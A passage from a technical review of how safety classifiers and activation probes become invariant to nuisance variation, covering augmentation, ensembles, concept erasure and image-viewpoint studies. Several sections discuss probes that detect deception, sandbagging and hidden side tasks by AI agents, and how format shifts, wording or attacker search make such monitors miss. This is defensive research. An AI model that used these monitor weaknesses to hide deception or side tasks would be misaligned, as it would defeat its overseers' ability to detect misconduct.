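A developer can also collect varied data instead of choosing transformations. Real traffic varies in phrasing, formatting and length, including in ways the developer never thought to list, and a classifier trained on it may learn to ignore these differences. Augmentation and consistency training can't target variation that nobody thought of, because somebody has to choose the transformations.

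Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate the contributions of data, augmentation and architecture in image models. They took the features that a network computes just before its final layer and measured

invariance = (b − d) / b

where d is the distance between the features of an image and those of its transformed copy, and b is the distance for two randomly chosen images. A value of 1 means that the transformation left the features unchanged, and a value of 0 means that it moved them as far apart as those of two unrelated pictures. They compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, which has much less knowledge of images built in, before and after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

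Training on the photographs was the main source of invariance in both the transformer and the convolutional network. It made their features more stable under shifts and changes in brightness and colour. The usual augmentation added only a little invariance to shifts and had no consistent effect on most other transformations. After training, the transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network, even though only the convolutional network has layers designed to handle them. Even the convolutional network needed varied training data to perform well, with accuracy rising from 63.5% without augmentation to 69.1% when training included randomly shifted copies.

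Training also made both models less invariant to rotation and shear. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that the models became more invariant to transformations that explain differences between photographs of the same class, and less invariant to those that don't. Rotating a bus doesn't change its label, but the models didn't learn invariance to rotation because photographers rarely tilt their cameras. This weakens the case for citing the result as evidence that training keeps useful sensitivity, as supporters of learned invariance might. Similarly, if a safety classifier's training traces all come from one scaffold, nothing in its data shows that the scaffold's format is irrelevant.

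These measurements are old, and they come from the last layers of image models. Activation probes often read a middle layer, where variation in the data may have less effect. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, trained one network on upright digits and another on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Only the late layers of the two networks differed in how they responded to rotation. In a separate experiment with photographs, however, training on random crops increased equivariance to shifts from the middle layers onward. Smaller networks also learned more of this equivariance in their intermediate layers than larger ones did, perhaps because they have less room to store several versions of a feature.

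A more recent measurement supports the claim that augmentation need not discard information. The *SEIS* method separately scores the invariance of a network's features and their equivariance, meaning how well they preserve the geometry of a transformation. *SEIS* (2026) reports that training an image classifier on rotated, shifted and rescaled images raised its equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. In an encoder-decoder network, augmentation raised the invariance score at the narrowest layer from about 0.09 to 0.18. Augmentation strengthened both properties, but an invariance score of 0.18 is far below the 1 that a guarantee would provide.

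### What augmentation does to the generalization gap

The generalization gap is the difference between a classifier's loss on new inputs and its loss on the training data. Bouyahia and colleagues derive an upper limit on its average size for a classifier trained with augmentation:

gap ≤ R · ( √(2K) + √(2I₁/m) + √(2I₂/n) )

R depends on how widely the loss varies and is ½ if the loss always lies between 0 and 1. The other quantities describe three ways training can mislead the developer.

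- K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original data and the augmented data. It is zero when the two have the same distribution.
- I₁ is the mutual information between the m training examples and the trained classifier, which measures how much the classifier has memorized about those particular examples.
- I₂ is the mutual information between the classifier and the n sampled transformations. It is small when training with a different sample would have produced nearly the same classifier. (The full bound averages this term over the training examples.)

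Stronger augmentation tends to lower I₁, because the classifier sees each example in many versions and can't rely on its exact form. It also raises K, because the training data look less like ordinary traffic. Bouyahia and colleagues work this out exactly for the simple problem of estimating an average from data with added noise. As the noise grows, the memorization term falls to zero and the term with K grows without limit. They conclude that moderate augmentation gives the best balance.

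The right balance for a safety classifier depends on which inputs the developer cares about. Suppose 1% of real requests are in legal prose, but augmentation raises that share to half of the training data. This shift is a disadvantage if the developer wants few false alarms on ordinary traffic. If the developer instead wants good performance on the augmented mixture, because attackers will choose unusual wordings, the term with K disappears. The bound does not apply in either case to a wording or format that is absent from both the real traffic and the sampled transformations.

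### Ensembles and inputs far from the training data

The most serious objection to learned invariance is that it holds near the training data and fades elsewhere. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that image models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on out-of-distribution images. More data and larger models can shrink this kind of error on a given test set, but that doesn't prove that the model is invariant on other inputs.

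*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that the average output f̄ of an ensemble trained with augmentation is exactly equivariant. An ensemble is a collection of networks with the same architecture that start from different random weights, train separately and have their outputs averaged. For a classifier whose label should not change under a group of transformations, equivariance means f̄(gx) = f̄(x) for every g in the group. The result holds at every stage of training and for every possible input x, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

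The theorem assumes that the transformations form a finite group and act on the input as linear maps, as rotations of an image do. The training set must contain every transformed version of each example. The networks must be infinitely wide and trained by gradient descent on squared error, and the average is taken over all possible starting weights, which amounts to an infinite ensemble.

For fully connected networks, the proof resembles the one for averaging over a group. When a network is infinitely wide, the ensemble's prediction takes the form

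f̄(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · Θ(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the augmented training set, aᵢ is a weight that training assigns to example i, and Θ is a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs, known as the neural tangent kernel. Random starting weights favour no orientation, so turning both inputs leaves their similarity unchanged, and Θ(gx, xᵢ) = Θ(x, g⁻¹xᵢ). The augmented training set contains g⁻¹xᵢ as well, with the same label and the same weight a. Replacing x by gx therefore only reorders the terms of the sum. No step requires x to be close to a training example.

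*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes several of these assumptions. Its proof covers networks of ordinary width, continuous groups such as all rotations, and training on randomly chosen versions of each input instead of all of them. It still requires the starting weights to have a symmetric distribution and the architecture not to favour one version of the input over another. Under these conditions, for each transformation g, every possible network has a counterpart that responds to x as the first network responds to gx. The two are equally likely at the start, and they stay equally likely because training on augmented data affects both in the same way. The average over all networks is therefore invariant, even though most individual networks are not.

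This is the strongest theoretical reply to the charge because it gives an ordinary architecture the same guarantee as a specially designed one, over the same unlimited range of inputs. Small ensembles come fairly close to it in practice. Gerken and Kessel trained networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. They counted how many of the four quarter-turn versions of a digit received the same label as the upright one. The average was 3.41 for single networks, 3.85 for ensembles of 100, and exactly 4 for an equivariant network. With 16 rotations, the ensemble scored 15.2 and the equivariant network 15.1. The equivariant network fell short of 16 because turning a pixel grid by 22.5 degrees makes its built-in symmetry inexact. The networks could only assign clothing labels to the digits, so every label was wrong and the test measured only whether the labels agreed.

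The guarantee extends to new content, but only under the transformations used in training. An ensemble trained on every order of a tool list would give the same output for any order, even in traces about unfamiliar crimes, but its output could still change when a tool has a new name. The theorem also doesn't cover paraphrases, because they don't form a group or act as linear maps. The proof therefore covers transformations for which a designer could have built in invariance anyway, but not the variation in language that makes learning attractive.

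A further obstacle for guard models is that they start from a pretrained language model, so 100 copies fine-tuned from the same checkpoint don't have symmetric starting weights. In the experiments in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, ensembles of 1,000 networks that met neither condition still moved towards invariance during training, although no theorem yet explains why. After training only on digits, they gave the same label to an average of 3.66 of the four rotated versions of each photograph, compared with 3.89 for ensembles that met the conditions.

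An ensemble of 100 networks needs 100 training runs and 100 evaluations per input. Feature averaging over a group of four transformations gives exact invariance with four evaluations. An ensemble needs fewer evaluations than feature averaging only when the group has more transformations than the ensemble has networks, and Gerken and Kessel found that larger groups need more networks to reach the same degree of invariance.

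### The cost of 100,000 combinations

Suppose five nuisance variables affect an agent trace: the wording of the request, its length, the file format, the tool names and the position of the harmful step. If each can take ten values, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. A classifier that pools over all of them has to evaluate 100,000 versions of every trace it receives, and it may not be able to construct them all.

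Augmentation uses most of its compute once, during training. A developer with 10,000 labelled traces could give each one 20 randomly chosen combinations and train on the resulting 200,000 examples. If a training step takes about three times as much compute as an evaluation, one pass over these examples takes as much as 600,000 evaluations. Full pooling would use that much on its first six traces. Averaging over only 20 random combinations would reach the same total after 30,000 traces, but it would be only approximately invariant.

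Pooling becomes practical if the problem factorizes, meaning that each variable adds its own amount to the score, whatever the values of the others. The average over all 100,000 combinations then follows from 46 evaluations, one for the trace as received and nine more for each of the five variables. If software can reset a variable to a standard value, for instance by sorting the tool list, that variable needs no averaging. Wording is unlikely to factorize so neatly, because a change of phrasing can matter more in a long document than in a short message.

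Learning invariance from data works if the variables interact only weakly, which is also the condition under which pooling takes little compute. With 10,000 random draws, each value of each variable appears about 1,000 times and each pair of values about 100 times. The draws cover less than 10% of all possible combinations, so the classifier has to infer the rest from the values and pairs it has seen.

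The number of combinations matters less for average performance than it seems. The term with I₂ in the bound above measures the error from training on a sample of the transformations. Bouyahia and colleagues limit this term to R·√(2 ln|G| / n) for a finite group G. That limit appears to be too low, because it counts the information in only one draw from G, and n independent draws can carry n times as much. A safer limit is R·√(2 ln|W| / n), where |W| is the number of classifiers that training could produce, since the choice among them can carry at most ln|W| of information about the sampled transformations. With 1,000 candidate classifiers, a loss between 0 and 1 and 1,000 sampled combinations, the term is at most 0.06, whether G contains 100,000 combinations or ten billion. For a neural network, |W| is so large that neither formula gives a useful number. But opinion polls rely on the same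 principle, that the accuracy of an average depends on the size of the random sample and hardly at all on the size of the population.

An attacker looks for the rare cases that a classifier misses. If a classifier catches a harmful request in 99.9% of the 100,000 combinations, 100 still get through, and an attacker who tries combinations at random will need about 1,000 attempts to find one. Training on the worst of several sampled versions, as in the fourth row of the table, is meant to find these failures before an attacker does. Yang and colleagues found that going from one sampled version to ten helped considerably, and that going from ten to 20 added little while taking about three times as long. However, their images varied in only three ways, and with 100,000 combinations, ten random draws would include one of the 100 failures only about 1% of the time.

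## The case for finding the irrelevant variation in data and then removing it

A developer who can't write a rule for rewording a request can still measure how rewording changes a classifier's features. The developer can run a few hundred requests through a language model in both plain and formal wording, compare the activations, and then use a fixed computation to remove the difference from every later input. As in learned invariance, the description of the nuisance variable (here, wording) comes from data, but the removal works the same way on every input. The method works under unseen conditions only if the nuisance variable affects new inputs as it affected the original data.

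### Projection

Suppose formal wording moves an activation x along one direction, given by a vector u of length 1. Projection replaces x by

x′ = x − (u·x)u

Projection replaces an activation x with x′ = x − (u·x)u, where u is a unit vector. This removes the component of x along u, because u·x′ = u·x − (u·x)(u·u) = 0. If a change of wording shifts the activation to x + tu, projection gives the same x′ for every t. A probe that reads x′ is therefore exactly invariant to these shifts, including shifts much larger than any in the data. If 500 lines of code moved an activation by 1 along u and 100,000 lines moved it by 200, projection would remove both shifts. If the longer file also moved the activation in another direction, projection would not remove the whole shift.

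In the following two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents formality.

| Request | Activation | After removing u = (0, 1) | Coordinate left after removing a badly estimated u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful, plain | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.86 |
| Harmless, formal | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | −1.11 |
| Harmful, formal | (2, 3) | (2, 0) | 0.74 |

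A probe that adds half of the second coordinate to the first, with a threshold of 1, gives the harmless formal request a score of 1.5 and wrongly flags it. Projecting out the direction (0, 1) gives the formal requests the same activations as the plain ones, which removes the false alarm.

Projection weakens the classifier if u also carries information about the label. If formal wording moved activations along (0.6, 0.8), part of the difference between harmful and harmless requests would lie in that direction. Projection would change the full difference from (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96), reducing its length from 2 to 1.6. In general, the remaining distance is √(1 − c²) times the original, where c is the cosine of the angle between u and the direction of harm. At c = 0.9 the distance falls from 2 to 0.87, and at c = 1 it falls to 0, so the probe can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless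 ones.

The last column of the table shows what happens when the developer estimates u from unbalanced data. Suppose 80% of the formal requests in the data are harmful but only 20% of the plain ones. The average formal request is then (1.6, 3) and the average plain request is (0.4, 0). Their difference, (1.2, 3), is partly a difference in harm. Removing that direction leaves one coordinate, on which harmful formal requests score 0.74. A threshold of 0.93, halfway between the scores of harmful and harmless plain requests, misses them. The developer can avoid this error by comparing the same requests in both wordings, which gives a difference of (0, 3).

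### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact version of this method for linear classifiers. It aims for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the nuisance variable from the activations with a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the nuisance variable. One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality to show that a linear classifier's loss is never lower than it would be if each activation were replaced by the average for its value of the nuisance variable. If those averages are equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time and could only make a constant guess.

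For a nuisance variable with two values, such as plain and formal, the LEACE formula reduces to

r(x) = x − a(x)·δ, where a(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which must be invertible for this form. Ordinary projection along δ also makes the group averages equal. LEACE subtracts a different multiple of δ, chosen to change the activations as little as possible on average while meeting the guarantee.

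In a test on short biographies, LEACE removed gender from the features of BERT, an early language model. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap in how well the classifier recognized the professions of women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the features without gender raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. Making the average features of women and men equal across the whole dataset evidently left differences between women and men in the same profession.

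Linear guardedness is weaker than invariance. If formal wording raises the scores of half of all requests by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, the average score stays the same but individual verdicts still change. A nonlinear classifier, such as a guard model, may also recover the nuisance variable from features even when no linear classifier can.

The guarantee is exact only on the data used to compute the formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the squared difference remaining on new data grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. A developer who erases a direction from activations with 4,000 dimensions therefore needs many thousands of examples, even if the new inputs come from the same conditions.

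### When the nuisance variable predicts the label

The error in the last column of the table would remain if the developer used LEACE on the same unbalanced data. Let β be the share of formal requests that are harmful minus the share of plain requests that are harmful, which is 0.6 in the example. Let d be how much higher a harmful request scores than a harmless one of the same wording, which is 1.86 after the projection. He and colleagues show that if the group averages are equal, a formal request must score βd lower than a plain request with the same label, or about 1.11 lower in the example (0.6 × 1.86). No linear method that equalizes the averages can avoid this offset if β is not zero and the score still detects harm.

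Their alternative is to compute the effect of the nuisance variable separately within each label and remove both resulting directions. In the example, formal wording adds (0, 3) to both harmful and harmless requests, so this method finds the correct u. The method needs examples with known labels and wording for setup, but no labels at deployment.

He and colleagues tested the method on image features, aiming to protect privacy. In one test, classifiers had to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays after the method removed information about whether a chest tube was present. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The new method recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and a margin set in advance limited how much more it could reveal about the tube. All the images came from one hospital, so the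 test doesn't cover unseen conditions.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments in English, German and French. Language was the nuisance variable, and they progressively strengthened its association with toxicity in the training data. Their variant of LEACE removes the nuisance variable but preserves the covariance between the features and the label. As the association grew stronger, this variant remained more accurate than LEACE on test data without any association.

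However, Holsteg and colleagues also prove that both methods give identical predictions if the developer then retrains a linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Both methods remove the same direction, and retraining can compensate for any other difference between them. The advantage in their experiment therefore depended on regularization, and the offset βd affects their method too.

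### Choosing which directions to keep

A probe may rely on many irrelevant features that nobody has identified, so a developer can't erase them one at a time. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) instead kept a few directions and discarded the rest. They used linear probes to detect deceptive answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. All the training examples came from one dataset, in which the model plays a role and has an opportunity to lie. Removing ambiguous cases left 172 deceptive and 59 honest answers.

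They tested the probes on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit using inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden its use of inside information and is asked to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, it is instructed to do badly on some tasks deliberately.

Yoo and Skapars averaged the activations at layer 15 over each answer and computed the first 100 principal components of the averages on the training data. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The table gives the AUROC on the two datasets where the choice of components made a large difference.

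| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row comes from a search that added one component at a time. At each step it trained a probe on the role-play data with each candidate component and kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The resulting probes performed nearly as well as those trained on the target datasets when tested on target examples that the search had not used.

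The search fit the probe's weights on the role-play data but used the target labels to choose which components the probe could use. A developer facing unseen conditions has no such labels, and one who had them could do slightly better by training on them directly. The search therefore shows that the role-play data can produce a probe that works elsewhere, but it doesn't give the developer a way to find it.

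The chosen components also differed between targets. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, it selected 30 different components across the three targets. Only five were chosen for more than one target, and none for all three. The search can pick one of several equally good components by chance, so the overlap may understate what the targets have in common. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that components chosen for one kind of deception will work for another.

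Simple selection rules that don't need target labels did much worse than the search. Choosing the components with the most variance matched the search only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the probe on all activations already had an AUROC of 0.874. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked about as well as no selection. Even choosing the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the target failed on Sandbagging, where AUROC fell below chance when the weights came from role-play data.

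The most successful method without target labels used the language model GPT-5-mini as a judge. For each component, the model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other settings. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in both runs. One component with this score contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details.

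This selection closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. An AUROC of 0.662 is too low for a reliable monitor. The study covers one language model and one training dataset, and doesn't test whether a threshold set on role-play data would hold on the other datasets.

### Subtracting a shared bias

Subtraction can remove a bias that nobody has identified, provided that it affects two measurements equally. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use this to monitor AI agents. Their probes read the activations of the agent's own model and detect statements that the model believes to be false. After each step of the agent's work, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then run the model once with the answer "No." already filled in and once with "Yes.". The contrast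 score is the difference between the probe's two scores:

contrast(x) = s(x, "No.") − s(x, "Yes.")

If the agent has worked on a hidden task, "No." is a lie and the contrast should be high. Suppose a step on a hidden task scores 2 with "No." and −1 with "Yes.", while an honest step scores −1 with "No." and 1.5 with "Yes." Subtracting the "Yes." score from the "No." score gives contrasts of 3 and −2.5. Suppose an unfamiliar log format then adds 2 to every score. The honest step now scores 1 with "No.", so a monitor that used only this score with a threshold of 0 would raise a false alarm. The contrasts are still 3 and −2.5 because the added 2 cancels in the subtraction.

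The bias cancels exactly only if it adds the same amount to both scores. For their two simpler kinds of probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues apply a logistic function to each score before subtracting. The contrast for the hidden task would then be 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61 in the familiar format but 0.98 − 0.73 = 0.25 in the unfamiliar one, where a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. A format that makes the probe less sensitive to lies would also reduce the contrast, with or without the logistic function.

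The probes were trained on FIBS, which contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 data families. Most consist of a conversation followed by a question and a truthful or false answer. Since honest and deceptive conversations can each end in either kind of answer, the probe can't rely on the earlier conversation alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two simulated environments in which some agents have instructions to complete a hidden task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the probes used all the training data, so varied data was still useful even with subtraction.

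These results don't isolate the effect of subtraction. In a test on politically censored topics, every probe on the larger Qwen models improved when the researchers made two changes at once, adding a follow-up question and computing the contrast. The published detection rates at a 1% false positive rate also use thresholds set on the test data, so they don't show whether a threshold would still work if the format changed.

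The wording of the follow-up question is itself a nuisance variable. On SHADE-Arena, changing it altered a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on those with 9 billion parameters or more. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) read the activations at the model's answer to a single question, without subtraction. Three wordings gave median balanced accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, and the best wording differed between models. A developer can at least keep the question's wording fixed, unlike that of users' requests.

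If the developer can measure the nuisance variable, regression can estimate how much to subtract from each score. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) adjusts probe scores in this way for the number of tokens, the letter of a multiple-choice answer and the probability the model assigned to that answer. If scores rise by 0.1 per 1,000 tokens in the data, the adjustment subtracts 0.1 per 1,000 tokens from each score. It would subtract 10 from the score of a 100,000-token input, which is correct only if the trend continues that far. If longer inputs in the data are also more often harmful, the adjustment removes part of the harm signal too, as projection did in the unbalanced example.

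### Converting inputs to a standard form

Canonicalization converts all versions of an input to one standard form before the input is classified. If the conversion is exactly invariant, the whole classifier is too, which follows from Kvinge and colleagues' result on two-part networks. For example, sorting an agent's tool list is exactly invariant to the order of the tools.

A developer can apply the same idea to language by translating every request into English, or to agent traces by converting the logs of different scaffolds into one format. Translation doesn't remove all the variation, because the same request in two languages will often produce different English sentences. The classifier also inherits the translator's errors. If translation loses the harmful meaning of 3% of harmful requests, and the classifier misses 5% of the rest, the combined miss rate is 3% + 0.97 × 5%, or about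 7.9%. An attacker can raise this rate by using slang or code words that the translator handles badly.

The standard form also has to suit the classifier. In *How to make your foundation model equivariant*, Mondal, Panigrahi and Rajeswar give the example of a converter that turns every picture upside down before passing it to a network trained on upright ones. The network fails even though the converter is consistent. They train a small network to choose the orientation, with a penalty that keeps its choices close to the orientations in the training data. They added it to Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects in images, to handle rotations by 90 degrees. This required 0.3% more parameters and 7.3% more computing time, whereas averaging over the four rotations would take four times as long. For a guard model trained mostly on English chat, the equivalent would be to convert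 inputs to English chat, even if another format were easier to produce.

A log converter can also alert the developer to unseen conditions, such as a new log format, if it rejects any field it doesn't recognize. The developer can then send those traces to a human reviewer. A converter that silently drops unknown fields is dangerous, because it could delete the tool call that did the harm and pass a harmless-looking trace to the classifier.

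## Evidence from images: does learned invariance reach unseen viewpoints?

Most tests of whether learned invariance reaches unseen conditions use pictures of objects, with viewpoint as the nuisance variable. An airplane is an airplane from any angle, so the correct label is always known. Researchers can also render a 3D model of the airplane from any angle and choose exactly which views the training data contain, which is more control than anyone has over the wording of requests.

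### Rotation in the image plane and in depth

Turning a photograph upside down, which is a rotation in the image plane, moves its pixels without losing any information. A program can compute every rotated version from a single picture, apart from small errors on the pixel grid, so a designer can make a classifier invariant to these rotations by averaging over the versions.

When an object turns on its vertical axis, it rotates in depth, so some of its surfaces disappear and others come into view. No computation on a picture of a car's front can recover a sticker on the rear window. Rotations in depth also form a group, but they act on the object in front of the camera. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, distinguish such groups from those that act directly on the data. A classifier can't compute an object's other views from one picture,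 so it has to have learned what such objects look like from other sides. Rotation in depth is therefore the harder test for learned invariance, and possibly the closer match for changes in wording.

### Pooling over stored views

*Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (Anselmi, Poggio and colleagues, 2013) describes a theory of how the brain recognizes objects from new angles. In this theory, "simple cells" in the visual system hold stored views, and "complex cells" pool the outputs of several simple cells.

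Suppose the brain has stored a familiar object t in every orientation in the image plane, as the views g₁t, g₂t and so on. Each simple cell measures how well the incoming picture x matches one stored view, which we can write as the inner product ⟨x, gᵢt⟩. If x turns by g, the match becomes

⟨gx, gᵢt⟩ = ⟨x, g⁻¹gᵢt⟩

because turning two pictures together doesn't change how well they match. The view g⁻¹gᵢt is also in the store, so turning x only reorders the list of matches, and the pooled value stays the same. The argument never requires x to be a familiar object. Views of one object can therefore make the brain's response to an entirely new object invariant.

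In the theory, the complex cell learns from experience which views to pool. A turning object produces its views one after another, and a rule that connects cells that fire together will link those views. Like the projection methods described earlier, the theory combines a fixed computation with a description of the nuisance variable that comes from data.

The equation above does not hold for rotation in depth, because turning an object in depth is not a transformation of its image. Stored views of one object help recognize another only if both change in similar ways as they turn, as two faces do. Anselmi and colleagues consider their theory consistent with the separate modules for faces and bodies in the primate brain. *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* (2016) applies the same idea to videos of people. In one of its models, each unit pools templates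 from all videos of one actor performing one action, whatever the camera angle, so it should respond to a runner's torso in any 3D pose.

### Transfer from fully seen objects

Artificial networks might acquire this kind of invariance from training alone. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 airplanes apart. The training images showed some airplanes in every orientation and the others only in a restricted range, rotated freely around one axis but by at most about 14 degrees either way around the other two. The test used the partially seen airplanes in the orientations left out of training, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

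Cooper and colleagues varied the number of fully seen airplanes from 10 to 40. The training set always contained 200,000 images, 4,000 per airplane, so any improvement came from a greater variety of airplanes and not from more data. They repeated the experiment with cars and with asymmetric figures made of blocks, which psychologists use to study mental rotation. The results were similar for two convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a network modelled on the visual cortex, in which some layers feed back into themselves.

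Accuracy on the missing orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects. It also rose when the fully seen objects were airplanes and the partially seen ones were block figures, or the reverse. But the gains were concentrated in a few kinds of orientation. To describe them, Cooper and colleagues predicted the accuracy at each orientation from its relation to the restricted range, using three properties:

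- **Small angles.** This is 1 − φ/π, where φ is the angle of the smallest turn that leads from a familiar view to the test view. It is close to 1 for views that differ only slightly from a familiar one.
- **Rotation in the image plane.** This is |c·e|, where c is the direction of the camera and e is the axis of the turn. It is 1 when the object turns purely in the image plane and 0 when the axis is at right angles to the camera's line of sight.
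- **Silhouette.** This repeats both measures for views with a similar outline, such as an airplane from the front and from behind.

A formula based on these properties correlated above 0.8 with the networks' accuracy in every version of the experiment. As the number of fully seen objects grew, the in-plane property became a better predictor and the small-angle property a worse one. So seeing more objects fully mainly helped the networks recognize in-plane rotations of familiar views. Accuracy stayed at or below chance in the orientations that the formula marked as out of reach, even when the networks had seen 40 of the 50 objects from every side.

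Cooper and colleagues fitted the formula to the networks' accuracy before using it to divide the orientations, so the division looks somewhat cleaner than it would under an independent rule. But the formula has only 12 adjustable numbers, so it could not have matched an arbitrary pattern. They also counted an orientation as within reach even if accuracy there was barely above chance, so "generalization" in this experiment doesn't mean that the networks were reliable.

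Neither pretraining the network on ImageNet photographs nor halving the data meaningfully changed the overall pattern. Augmenting all the pictures with random in-plane rotations also made little difference to it. This gave high accuracy on the orientations the network could already generalize to, because it turned them into training conditions, but accuracy on the remaining orientations did not rise above chance. An easily computed transformation therefore did not replace training on views of the objects from other sides.

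The networks' internal units suggest how the transfer works. For each unit, Cooper and colleagues compared its average response a in the familiar orientations with its average response b in the new ones:

invariance = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

A unit that responds at 0.8 and 0.6 scores 1 − 0.2/1.4, or 0.86. Networks with higher scores on the partially seen objects recognized those objects more accurately in new orientations. These scores also closely tracked the scores on fully seen objects. Cooper and colleagues infer that units learn to detect a part, such as a wing, on fully seen airplanes and then respond to the same part on partially seen ones. The evidence is correlational, since they did not test whether removing units lowered accuracy.

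When the networks had seen an object in every orientation during training, they almost always classified it correctly, even in orientations where their units scored low for invariance. They had learned to link each different-looking view to the same label separately. A network can therefore be accurate on conditions it has seen even when its features aren't invariant and won't transfer to unseen conditions.

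The training data also biased the networks against the correct answer. Every training picture from outside the restricted range showed a fully seen airplane, so a network could lower its loss by never predicting a partially seen one in those orientations. This bias may explain the scores below chance, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because it also applied to in-plane rotations, where the networks partly overcame it. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the remaining difficulty comes from parts of the object hiding other parts.

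### New combinations of object and viewpoint

The networks in Cooper and colleagues' experiment saw every orientation during training, but not every object in every orientation, so the test used new combinations of seen conditions. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied such combinations more directly in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* and got a more encouraging result.

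One of Madan and colleagues' datasets contains realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models. The viewing angles run from 0 to 90 degrees and are divided into five 18-degree ranges, giving 25 combinations of car and angle. Madan and colleagues held out five combinations, so that each car and each angle range was held out once. They then trained convolutional networks on increasing numbers of the remaining combinations, keeping the number of training images fixed. With more combinations in training, the networks became much more accurate on the held-out ones and slightly less accurate on those they had seen. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with digits in different positions and sizes.

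Madan and colleagues' success seems to conflict with Cooper and colleagues' failures, since walking around a car changes the view in depth, but the two experiments varied different things. Madan and colleagues added more views of the tested car, up to four of the five angles, whereas Cooper and colleagues added views of other objects and kept the tested object in its narrow range. Madan and colleagues checked that their gains did not simply come from training views closer to the test view. Even so, a network trained on four angles of a car has much less to infer than one trained on a single side.

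Madan and colleagues compared one network trained to identify both the car and the viewing angle with two separate networks, one for each task. The shared network was slightly better on the combinations of car and angle in the training data, but the separate networks were much better on held-out combinations. A developer who used ordinary validation data to choose between the designs would have picked the shared network, which generalized worse.

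The separate networks did better because their units specialized, according to Madan and colleagues. They score a unit's selectivity as (p − q)/(p + q), where p is its average response to its preferred car and q its average response to the other cars. Its invariance is 1 minus the difference between its strongest and weakest response to the preferred car across angles. Specialization is the square root of selectivity times invariance. A unit with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, whose response to the preferred car varies between 0.7 and 0.9, has a selectivity of 0.6, an invariance of 0.8 and a specialization of about 0.69. A unit that never responds would have perfect invariance but no selectivity, so its specialization would be zero.

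### When a network can fill in a missing view

Perin and Deny offer a theory of when training on some views lets a network infer others. Their first experiment used handwritten digits, each shown in eight orientations during training, except that one digit, such as 5, never appeared upright. Three kinds of network (fully connected, convolutional and transformer) learned the training data well and recognized new examples in familiar orientations. All three were much less accurate on upright 5s, although they had seen every other digit upright. Training for more than 1,000 passes over the data did not help.

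The theory treats a very wide network as a method that predicts labels from similarities between pictures, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. Take two digits in N orientations each, with the label +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. Arrange the 2N pictures in a ring so that the two digits alternate, and let K be the table of similarities between all pairs. If the similarity depends only on how far apart two pictures are on the ring, the error on a picture missing from training is

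error = (1/λₐ) / (average of 1/λ over all patterns)

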